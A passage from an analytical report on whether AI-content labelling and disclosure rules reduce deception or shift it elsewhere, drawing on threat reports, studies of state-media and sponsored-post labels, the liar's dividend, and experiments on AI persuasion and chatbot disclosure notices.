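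Text also suits someone avoiding labels because readers have no picture or voice to inspect for flaws. In another pro-Russian operation, a user generated long articles with ChatGPT, which African news sites published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The user had asked ChatGPT to write in the style of a human journalist, probably to hide the use of AI.

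Scammers moved their targets to private channels long before AI. In a scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, social media ads led young Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where human operators and AI pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". Platforms mostly label public posts, so a label could have appeared on the ads but probably not in the Telegram chats where the men lost their money.

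Some operations mainly hide who is speaking. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported on Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The institute listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that spread their messages through fake journalists and a think tank. An "AI-generated" label on the Burke Institute's papers could have been accurate without revealing the Russian accounts or the use of experts' names without their agreement.

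### Putting a false caption on real footage

Chrysidis and colleagues used keywords and an AI model to sort the corrected posts into three types. Their own manual checks matched this sorting about 90% of the time.

| Type of misleading post | Share of image cases | Share of video cases | Virality ratio, images | Virality ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage with a misleading caption | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
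| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

A virality ratio above 1 means that a type of post is more common among the most popular 1% of the posts than among all the posts. AI-made posts were less common than miscaptioned ones but more likely to spread widely.

Most of the posts in this collection would need no AI label even under a perfectly enforced rule. But deceptive actors were reusing old footage long before AI labels existed, so these figures do not show that labels pushed anyone towards it. The trend was instead towards AI-made media. The number of notes on such media rose steadily up to January 2026, often after the release of a new generator.

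X did little labelling in that period, so its data can't show whether a strict rule would lead deceivers to return to old footage. The switch would be easy, since someone who wanted to frighten the town about its water could repost the ten-year-old recording of the mayor without using AI.

### Publishing propaganda with the label on

The campaign against Takaichi is a rare example of labelled propaganda. One account on the Japanese art site Pixiv posted five cartoons mocking her under the campaign's hashtag, and four were listed as AI-generated. Nobody would mistake a cartoon for a recording, so the label did the campaign little harm. The campaign also had little audience to lose, since its most popular meme on Pixiv got 108 views.

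The experiments on persuasion suggest that this tactic could work. AI labels barely weakened written arguments, and deepfakes can damage politicians even when viewers suspect they are fake. In the study that Petrova describes, one deepfake made the US politician Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. A campaign could label such a video to comply with the rules and still hurt its target. But one obscure account is not enough to show that influence operations have adopted the tactic.

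### Have labelling rules changed anyone's tactics?

When the threat reports described here give a reason for a change of tactics, it is a refusal by the AI model or public exposure, never a labelling rule. China's market for removing labels is better evidence of a response to labelling rules, but it shows little about deceptive actors in particular.

Influence operations may not worry much about labels, because their reach depends more on other things. In one Russian-linked operation, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

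To show that a labelling rule changed deceptive actors' tactics, investigators would have to follow the same operations before and after it took effect, ideally alongside similar operations in countries without the rule. The EU's new labelling duties make such a study possible, but they have not applied long enough to provide much data.

### False labels and false verification

Deceivers could also try to discredit a genuine video by getting an AI label attached to it. This could work, since a false deepfake warning about an official's real confession made participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment less likely to conclude from it that the official was guilty.

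So far, however, most well-documented false labels are mistakes, such as the AI labels on human artists' drawings. The deliberate use of false labels to harm others is still mainly a prediction.

Deceptive actors can also present a fake as verified. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reports that when it asked chatbots about videos made with the AI video generator Sora, Grok described one as authentic footage from "Sora News", apparently mistaking Sora's watermark for a broadcaster's logo. The error was unintentional, but a deceptive actor could post such an answer as proof that a fake is real. No well-documented influence operation seems to have relied on forged Content Credentials.

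### The liar's dividend

People can also benefit from deepfakes without making any. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. When Guy Reffitt was accused of taking a handgun to the January 2021 Capitol riot, his lawyer argued that the evidence might be AI-generated, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Liar's dividend*.

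In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up statement from the politician calling the story or video fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another accused political opponents of a smear. A control group saw no response from the politician.

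Among participants who read about the scandal, the version about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations (SD), and the version blaming opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Among participants who watched the scandal on video, three of the four tests found no significant gain. In the fourth, run in November 2022, the version blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 SD.

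In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested whether politicians benefit from calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany each watched a genuine video of an American politician slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Leadership ratings averaged about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. Participants were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video after the deepfake claim than after the apology, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Convincing AI video was still rare in early 2024, so people may be readier to doubt a recording now.

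This is weaker evidence of a liar's dividend than the 1.2-point gap suggests. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and apologising for being drunk at work could lower ratings by itself. In the researchers' analysis, doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The sample was also small and mostly students. The liar's dividend is well established for written reports but uncertain for video.

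A false denial may be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses international criminal trials, where a commander might claim that a recording of an unlawful order used a cloned voice. The claim can have procedural value even if the judges reject it, presumably because the prosecution must spend time and money answering it. Audiences can also reject evidence that the accused has not disputed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people who dismiss true but unwelcome information because they think it is a deepfake.

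AI labels do little to counter a false claim that a genuine video is fake. The video has no AI label, but neither do most deepfakes, so the missing label doesn't show that it is real. A valid signature from the camera would be much better evidence. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that once most authentic recordings have signatures, it will become easier to deny the ones that don't, for the same reason that authenticity labels can make unlabelled footage look suspicious. A politician filmed on an old phone that doesn't sign its recordings would then find it easier to claim that the footage is fake.

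### Can the rules still catch careless deceivers?

Defenders of labelling rules can argue that the rules are useful even if they don't stop experts, because they may catch careless people, make evasion harder and give authorities grounds for penalties. There is limited evidence for each of these benefits.

Marks do help people who check a clip catch some careless reposting. When a video of the Ukrainian flag flying from the Statue of Liberty spread as real, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact noticed a Sora watermark in the corner and traced the clip to a TikTok post that carried an AI label (*Video of Ukrainian flag on Statue of Liberty is fake*). The video had already spread widely by then. In most of NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok correctly cited the watermark as a sign of AI, and it seemed to make them search more thoroughly for fact-checks. Gemini also recognised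 images from Google's own generator in all five tests in which the visible watermark was missing.

Removing a label costs $1.40 at the cheap end of the Chinese market, a price that would hardly put off a scammer. Custom services charge much more, which suggests that thorough removal is harder. Nobody seems to have measured whether these prices deter anyone.

Marks might also make deceivers easier to find. Yu Yonghe, a senior official at China's internet regulator, defends the rules partly by arguing that they make content traceable, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Xinhua cites researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University who say that tracing the people behind AI-made fake news took 12 hours in one cross-border investigation, compared with an average of 72 hours before. A single case is weak evidence of how much time is usually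 saved, and this one may have been easy.

The strongest argument for labelling rules is that a missing label is easier to prove than an intention to deceive. In China's February 2026 campaign, failing to label AI content was enough to get an account removed. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action the authorities have disclosed since labelling became mandatory. The published totals don't show how many of the removed accounts were deceptive or how many of their owners opened new ones. Experts quoted by Xinhua also say the penalties need to be clearer.

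Authorities will struggle to fine operators in another country, but platforms can remove their accounts. The investigators who uncovered the network aimed at Canadians concluded that its operators were almost certainly outside North America, but did not establish who they were or what they wanted. TikTok and Instagram would not need that information to remove the accounts, because undisclosed AI video breaks their rules. On 11 November 2026, a week after the investigators stopped collecting data, all of the accounts were still active.

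## Do disclosure rules reduce deception or move it elsewhere?

Threat reports describe individual operations, so they cannot show whether deception as a whole rises or falls. A labelling rule might stop thousands of careless fakes that no investigator would write about. It might also push a few skilled operators towards tactics that fool more people than their AI videos did.

A disclosure rule reduces deception if, across all formats and channels, fewer people end up with false beliefs than would have without it. It displaces deception if deception falls in the content the rule covers but rises elsewhere. A rule can do both at once. The displacement rate is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall in the covered content.

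Suppose misleading posts fool 1,000 people a day, 400 through AI-made video and 600 through everything else. After a labelling rule, AI-made video fools only 200. If the other posts still fool 600, the rule has cut the total to 800. If they now fool 750 because deceptive actors have switched to them, the total is 950 and the switch has cancelled 75% of the gain. If they fool 900 for the same reason, the total is 1,100 and the rule has increased the number of people fooled.

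Counting labelled posts doesn't show whether disclosure rules reduce deception or move it elsewhere. The number of labels could rise while every deceptive post stayed unlabelled. The number of unlabelled AI fakes could fall because deceivers gave up, or because they switched to old footage. Counting fakes also gives one that fooled nobody the same weight as one that fooled a million people.

No study seems to have measured total deception before and after an AI labelling mandate. China's published figures count removals and penalties, and the EU's rules are four months old. The corrected posts come from X, which did little labelling, and include only those that other users chose to correct.

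Research on a ban shows how such a measurement could work. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) studied the EU's March 2022 ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. It measured whether ordinary users' tweets about the war sounded more like Russian or Ukrainian government accounts, rather than counting the outlets' posts. It compared users in five EU countries with users in Britain and Switzerland, where the ban did not apply, using 775,616 English-language tweets.

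The ban cut the average pro-Russian slant by 63% among users who had interacted with the outlets before and by 17% among other users, but in the first group the effect was clear only in the first week. The most active suppliers of pro-Russian posts did not tone them down, and the busiest of them may have posted more, although that group was small. If the study had counted only RT's own posts, the ban would have looked completely successful. The study ends after two weeks because Britain then banned the outlets too. A label leaves an outlet in place, so it creates less of a gap for others to fill than a ban does.

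### Labels on state media

Labels that name the government behind a news outlet are the closest precedent for AI labels on social media. Twitter began labelling Chinese and Russian state media in August 2020. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts. Sharing fell as soon as the labels appeared and stayed lower, especially for political content. The China Media Project compared 33 accounts over the 50 days before and after the change. Likes and shares per tweet fell by more than 20% for the three largest accounts.

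Twitter also stopped recommending these accounts when it introduced the labels. A tweet that fewer people see gets fewer shares, even if nobody reads its label. The China Media Project says it cannot separate the effects of the two changes in its figures.

The same problem affects the evidence from 2023, when Twitter, soon to become X, dropped the labels on 21 April. *X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023) compared 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts over the 90 days before and after that date. Likes and reposts rose by 70%, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million, although the accounts posted about as often as before. RT's figure nearly doubled. But Twitter had already stopped limiting such accounts around 29 March, according to DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023). Within days of that change,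 several accounts that had been losing followers for months began gaining them, while their labels were still on.

For about three weeks, the accounts had labels but no limits on their reach. Comparing those weeks with the weeks just after 21 April would nearly isolate the labels' effect, but neither analysis makes this comparison. Nine of the 12 accounts also subscribed to X's premium service, which promotes subscribers' posts.

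A randomised experiment suggests that the labels themselves did little. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* tested Twitter's actual design on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. Average belief in false tweets was 1.96 on a four-point scale with a tag and 1.92 without one, no measurable difference. A fact-check label lowered it to 1.73. Only 15% to 31% of those who saw a state-media tag could correctly recall it, depending on the version, compared with 52% for the fact-check label. The experiment measured belief, not sharing, so it does not rule out an effect on engagement.

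Facebook introduced its own labels in June 2020, and their effect depended on whether people noticed them and what they thought of the country named. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* combines two randomised experiments with data from real posts. Labels reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese pages among people who noticed them, but a label naming a well-liked country such as Canada could increase it. The data from real posts need the same caution as Twitter's, because on 17 June 2020 Facebook also began blocking state-controlled outlets' advertisements to Americans, according to Gleicher's (2020) company post, *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*.

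YouTube began labelling state-funded channels for American viewers in February 2018. Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2021), in *Look Who's Watching*, coded 8,071 comments on videos that five of these channels had posted in the three days before or after the change. Likes fell only for RT, but comments on RT's videos also became 30% less likely to be critical and 70% less likely to criticise RT as a source. Sceptical viewers may have left once they saw the label, leaving a friendlier audience. Six days of videos are too few to rule out a change in the news itself as the cause, and many commenters may have lived outside the United States and seen no label.

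None of these studies measured whether propaganda moved to unlabelled channels, although many were available. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Facebook failing to label 91% of posts containing Russian propaganda about Ukraine* found that most posts sharing Russian state-media articles had no label. Facebook labelled the outlets' own pages, but most of the posts came from other pages and groups. The 91% figure shows a gap in coverage, but without a figure from before the labels, it can't show whether the rule caused propaganda to move.

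Like these older labels, AI labels work only if viewers notice them and think worse of what they describe. The comparison is weaker for deceptive actors. A platform can label RT from a list, and RT cannot escape the label without giving up the account its followers know, but the maker of the mayor clip can open a new account in minutes.

### Rules on sponsored posts

Influencers face a choice much like the one AI labelling rules create. They can disclose that a company paid for a post and lose some likes, or say nothing and risk a fine. In October 2016, Germany's media regulators clarified that advertising law covered social media, and courts began fining influencers in 2017. Spain had no comparable rules.

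Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, used Spain as the comparison for Germany. An earlier version, Ershov and Mitchell (2021), describes the design in detail. From 12,000 Instagram influencers, they matched about 600 Germans with about 600 similar Spaniards and tracked them from 2014 to 2019. They found disclosed advertisements by searching for words such as "#ad", and undisclosed ones by using lists of commercial words and programs trained on the language of disclosed advertisements.

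German influencers disclosed much more after the change, so it would have looked successful if judged only by the number of labels. But sponsored content also rose, by 12% in the published estimate. In an earlier version of the paper, its share of posts rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on how the researchers identified sponsored posts. Undisclosed advertising became more common too. Likes and comments fell overall, but undisclosed advertisements gained likes relative to ordinary posts.

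In the researchers' model, a disclosure rule could encourage advertising by making unlabelled posts more credible. Followers prefer genuine posts and judge an unlabelled post by its wording. Suppose 100 of an influencer's posts read like advertising and companies paid for 80 of them. Without labels, each post has a 20% chance of being genuine. If a rule puts labels on half of the paid posts, 60 unlabelled posts remain, and each has a 33% chance of being genuine. Followers can then reasonably pay more attention to those 60 posts, including the 40 hidden advertisements.

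Whether advertising then pays better depends on how strongly attention responds to trust. If attention is proportional to trust and labelled advertisements get no attention, the average for a paid post falls from 20 units of attention to about 17, because the unlabelled half get 33 each and the labelled half get nothing. If attention grows with the square of trust, the average rises from 4 units to about 5.6. In the second case, more advertising can be profitable even though the rule makes half of it worthless.

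The study's main weakness is that nobody could observe which posts companies had paid for. The programs detected between 72% and 82% of the advertisements known to be disclosed, but their average estimates of the share of posts that were sponsored ranged from 24% to 43%. The researchers also read only the captions. Still, errors that affected both countries equally would not create a rise in Germany alone, and the two countries had followed similar trends before the rules changed.

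Other evidence suggests that hidden advertising persists despite enforcement. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, by Ershov, He and Seiler, examined more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96% of influencer advertising was undisclosed. The share fell only slightly as enforcement became stricter. In 2025 consumer groups from 12 countries checked about 650 influencer posts and found that hidden advertising was still widespread, according to their European federation, BEUC.

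The extra trust in unlabelled advertisements is the same reaction as the implied authenticity effect, so it probably occurs with AI labels too, but the size of the response to that trust may not carry over. An influencer can quickly replace a holiday photograph with a paid one, because companies are waiting to buy the space. A state influence operation already posts as much as its budget and staff allow, and a slightly more trusting audience might not change that. The closest match to the influencer is a creator who earns money from views and posts both real and fabricated scenes.

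### Political advertising

There is less evidence on whether disclosure rules for online political advertising reduce deception or move it elsewhere, because the experiments with AI disclaimers measured how viewers rated candidates, not what campaigns did afterwards.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, had a more drastic result. Among other duties, it requires advertisements to carry a label identifying the sponsor, and Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. A count of unlabelled political advertisements on their services would therefore show a large improvement, but campaigns can still reach voters through ordinary posts, and it is unclear how much of their messaging moved there. AI labelling rules are unlikely to cause a similar withdrawal, because a social media company can manage without political advertisements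 but not without its users' posts.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change how people behave after they disclose. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants examined jars of coins and advised others, who saw the jars only briefly, on how much the coins were worth. Some advisers were paid more when the people they advised guessed too high. Advisers who disclosed this conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not disclose it, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra bias.

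*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for why advisers might exaggerate after making a disclosure. They may do it strategically, because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. According to a database entry on the study, a direct replication in 2019 succeeded and again found little sign that disclosure made people discount the advice more.

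The effect of disclosure depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers saw the norm as putting clients or themselves first. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect, which restrained them only when they did not have to disclose. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, a review by Cain and Banker (2020), argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

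For AI labels, moral licensing could affect only people who disclose, because someone who hides the use of AI has given no warning that could make them feel entitled to deceive. A campaign that has labelled an attack video, for example, might feel free to invent a worse quotation for its opponent. Strategic exaggeration could also affect creators who don't disclose, because those who expect the platform to add a label might make their videos more shocking to compensate. Neither idea has been tested for AI labels, because the experiments have measured how viewers react to content chosen by the researchers.

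### A net calculation for AI labels

The German experiment with Instagram posts can help estimate whether labels lower belief in fakes overall. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest weighing the drop in belief in labelled fakes against the rise in belief in unlabelled ones, once the share of fakes that carry labels is known. In the experiment, perceived authenticity fell by 0.091 for fakes labelled "AI-generated" and rose by 0.019 for unlabelled images.

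Let *c* be the share of fakes that carry a label and *s* the rise for the others. The average change across all fakes is:

*s*(1 − *c*) − 0.091*c*

This is negative only when *c* is greater than *s* / (*s* + 0.091). With *s* at 0.019, the threshold is about 17%.

With the non-significant estimate for unlabelled fakes alone, 0.011, it falls to about 11%.

| Share of fakes with a label | Average change if *s* = 0.019 | Average change if *s* = 0.011 |
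|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.014 | +0.006 |
| 17% | About 0 | −0.006 |
| 33% | −0.017 | −0.023 |
| 100% | −0.091 | −0.091 |

Labels would lower average belief slightly if they covered 33% of deepfakes, the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found labelled in their risk-keyword searches. An actor whose posts were labelled only 5% of the time would gain slightly from the rule. That rate is realistic. The network that targeted Canadians made videos from real creators' footage, and TikTok labelled 4% of them.

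These thresholds are uncertain even if the method is right. The margin of error on the 0.019 estimate alone would put the threshold anywhere from 6% to 25%.

The calculation also assumes that belief in unlabelled fakes rises by the same amount at every level of coverage, but the experiment tested only 50% coverage. If the rise were proportional to coverage, it would be 0.038*c*, and labels would lower average belief in fakes at any level of coverage. A constant rise is least plausible for a platform that labels very few fakes, because people who see almost no labels have little reason to infer anything from a missing one.

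Labels could more plausibly help a single evasive actor on a platform that labels many other people's posts. Viewers there see plenty of labels, so the actor's unlabelled fakes can seem more credible. The disclosure rule could then reduce belief in the average fake while helping the people who work hardest to avoid it.

The formula also counts every fake equally, although some reach far more people, and it assumes people notice labels in a real feed as often as in a survey. It leaves out deception without AI and any benefit from greater trust in genuine photographs. AI had generated about 16% of the misleading image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues studied. If a third of the AI-generated posts carried labels, only about 5% of all the misleading image posts would.

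Finally, the formula holds the number of fakes constant. If average belief in a fake were 0.40 without labels, a drop of 0.017 would be about 4%, and a 4 to 5% rise in the number of fakes would cancel it. For comparison, sponsored content on Instagram grew by 12% after Germany tightened its disclosure rules.

### The case for each answer

Labels could produce a real reduction in deception without stopping everyone, because marks can still catch some careless reposting. If labels cover a third of fakes, the calculation shows a net benefit under either estimate of the rise for unlabelled fakes.

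Disclosure rules could do some good even if every deceiver switched to another method, provided that method is less effective. Virality ratios for corrected posts on X suggest that if deceivers switched from AI images to real photographs with false captions, each post would be about 40% less likely to go viral. This assumes that the images themselves explain the difference, but it could also arise because people who use AI images have larger audiences or choose more exciting subjects.

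People who expect displacement can point out that honest creators accept labels and careless ones sometimes get them, while the actors with the most to gain from deception avoid them. Substitutes such as old recordings are easy to find. Even after the EU banned RT and Sputnik, a much stronger measure than labelling, the most active suppliers of slanted content kept going, and the discussion returned to its earlier slant within two weeks.

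The evidence suggests that disclosure rules slightly reduce casual deception with AI images and video, but do little or nothing to reduce deception by determined actors. The case that they cause a large rise in deception is weak. It rests mostly on advertising, where there is always demand for more paid posts, and on the claim that labels make unlabelled fakes more believable, an effect that may be zero.

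### How to find out

The EU's duty to label deepfakes began on the same day in every member state, so researchers can't compare early and late starters within the EU. They could still compare EU countries with Britain and Switzerland, as Caesmann and colleagues did. But platforms may apply the same labels everywhere, and tool makers may mark files for all their customers, so the rule could affect Britain and Switzerland too.

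A large platform could run a better test by introducing strict labelling in different language communities at randomly chosen dates over a year. Randomising by community is better than randomising by individual user, because people share posts with each other and a deceiver has no reason to change tactics when only a few viewers see labels. The platform should also vary the coverage, for example by labelling 10%, 50% or 90% of the AI-made posts it detects. That would show whether the rise in belief in unlabelled fakes is constant across coverage levels.

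Each month, reviewers would check a random sample of the posts people had viewed, without knowing whether the community had labels yet. They would record first whether each post was misleading, and then how it was made. Researchers would also survey residents about true and false claims in circulation, including those spread through private chats and other platforms. Investigators would track known deceptive networks throughout.

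If labels reduce deception, belief in false claims should fall as each community gets them and stay lower for months. If labels displace deception, AI-made fakes should become rarer while old footage, text or activity on other platforms increases to replace them. The expected drop of 0.017 is about 0.05 standard deviations, so even a simple survey comparing two groups, with one answer per person, would need roughly 6,000 people in each. Randomising whole communities would require more.

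Platforms have little reason to run such a test and publish the result. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative on open networks such as Bluesky, where outside researchers can change the app, feed or moderation service that volunteers use. Researchers could vary label coverage for several thousand people and measure their belief in labelled and unlabelled posts over months of normal browsing. They could not measure whether deception moves elsewhere, because an experiment of that size gives deceivers no reason to change what they do.

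## What can disclosure do about persuasive AI, and what else is needed?

Governments designed labels mainly for posts, but AI can also persuade people in conversation. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the town's tap water is safe, and a company that sells water filters has paid to influence the answers.

The mayor clip presents the same argument to everyone who sees it, but the chatbot can learn that the resident has a baby, answer each doubt as it comes up, and drop an argument that isn't working. No copy of the conversation circulates, so neighbours can't add a correction and fact-checkers can't trace it to its source, as Full Fact did with the Statue of Liberty video. A label stays beside a video, but twenty messages into a chat the resident may have forgotten the opening notice.

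### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

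| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with a chat about something else (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

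That information did not have to be correct to persuade people. The total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. A notice that the speaker is an AI does not help people recognise false claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

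Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human, or ask them whether they thought so. A 300-word reply within a second was a strong clue that the partner was an AI, so many people may have guessed. The experiments therefore measure how well AI persuades, but not how much disclosure would change its persuasiveness.

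### Hidden arguments in everyday use

People in these experiments were paid to discuss a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built it with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly had instructions to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used it without these instructions, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

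The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25).

The hidden arguments had few chances to work, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the secret version never saw a mention. The mentions were also brief. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject were no more persuaded than others. Timing may explain part of the gap between the hidden arguments and the open conversation, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. But even among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the hidden arguments had less than a third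 of the open conversation's effect.

All the participants knew they were using a chatbot, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material, but they did not know which side the chatbot would take. People who had the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had an unrelated chat did, yet it still moved them by 21 points. Knowing that the speaker is an AI, and even sensing an attempt to persuade, is evidently not enough to protect people.

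Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both secretly and effectively. A more forceful chatbot would be easier to notice, and even the restrained one they tested made people slightly less willing to keep using it. However, they tested only one instruction on one subject, and did not train the model to persuade. The worried resident also differs from most of their participants, because asking about the water gives the filter company an opening that the hidden arguments usually lacked.

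### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's approach in the week before Article 50 began to apply. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw the EU's "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same badge, a statement that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and the instructions themselves.

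| Notice | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| The speaker is an AI | 13.1 |
| The speaker is an AI, and it aims to change your opinion | 6.3 |

The AI notice had no measurable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The most likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the notice, at least 98% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Forgetting can't explain the result, because the banner stayed on the screen and 98% of those shown it remembered the label afterwards.

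A notice might matter more where people would otherwise think they were talking to a person, but experiments that create this false belief have produced conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. Some were told it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". It reduced belief by similar amounts in both groups, although only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards.

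*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

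The study may overstate that gap. The team removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been more trusting than the full group that knew it was an AI. The chatbot also used a blunt, human-sounding style in both groups, which may have seemed odd from an AI. Still, the result suggests that posing as a human can make an AI more persuasive on some subjects. A disclosure rule could remove that advantage from a bot that poses as a neighbour, but it would do little about a chatbot that people already know is an AI.

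### What disclosure protects besides opinions

People can have good reasons to want to know they are talking to an AI even if knowing doesn't change their opinions. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to post more than a thousand comments there. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

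In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject's importance justified it. The moderators replied that nobody needed to experiment on people who had not consented. The university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said the team would not publish the results and promised stricter ethical review, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

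The objection holds even if the bots changed no one's mind. Someone might tell a fellow survivor things they would never type into a chatbot, or spend an evening answering a stranger because they think the stranger cares. Disclosure would have let them leave or choose what to reveal, and they lost that choice even when the bots' arguments were sound.

Experiments on persuasion mostly miss this benefit, because they pay people to stay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat and point out that, in a real campaign, people could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. Even if a notice has no effect on people who stay, it could still reduce the number a campaign persuades if enough others leave when they see it.

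### What chatbot laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The law does not prescribe a particular design or require reminders.

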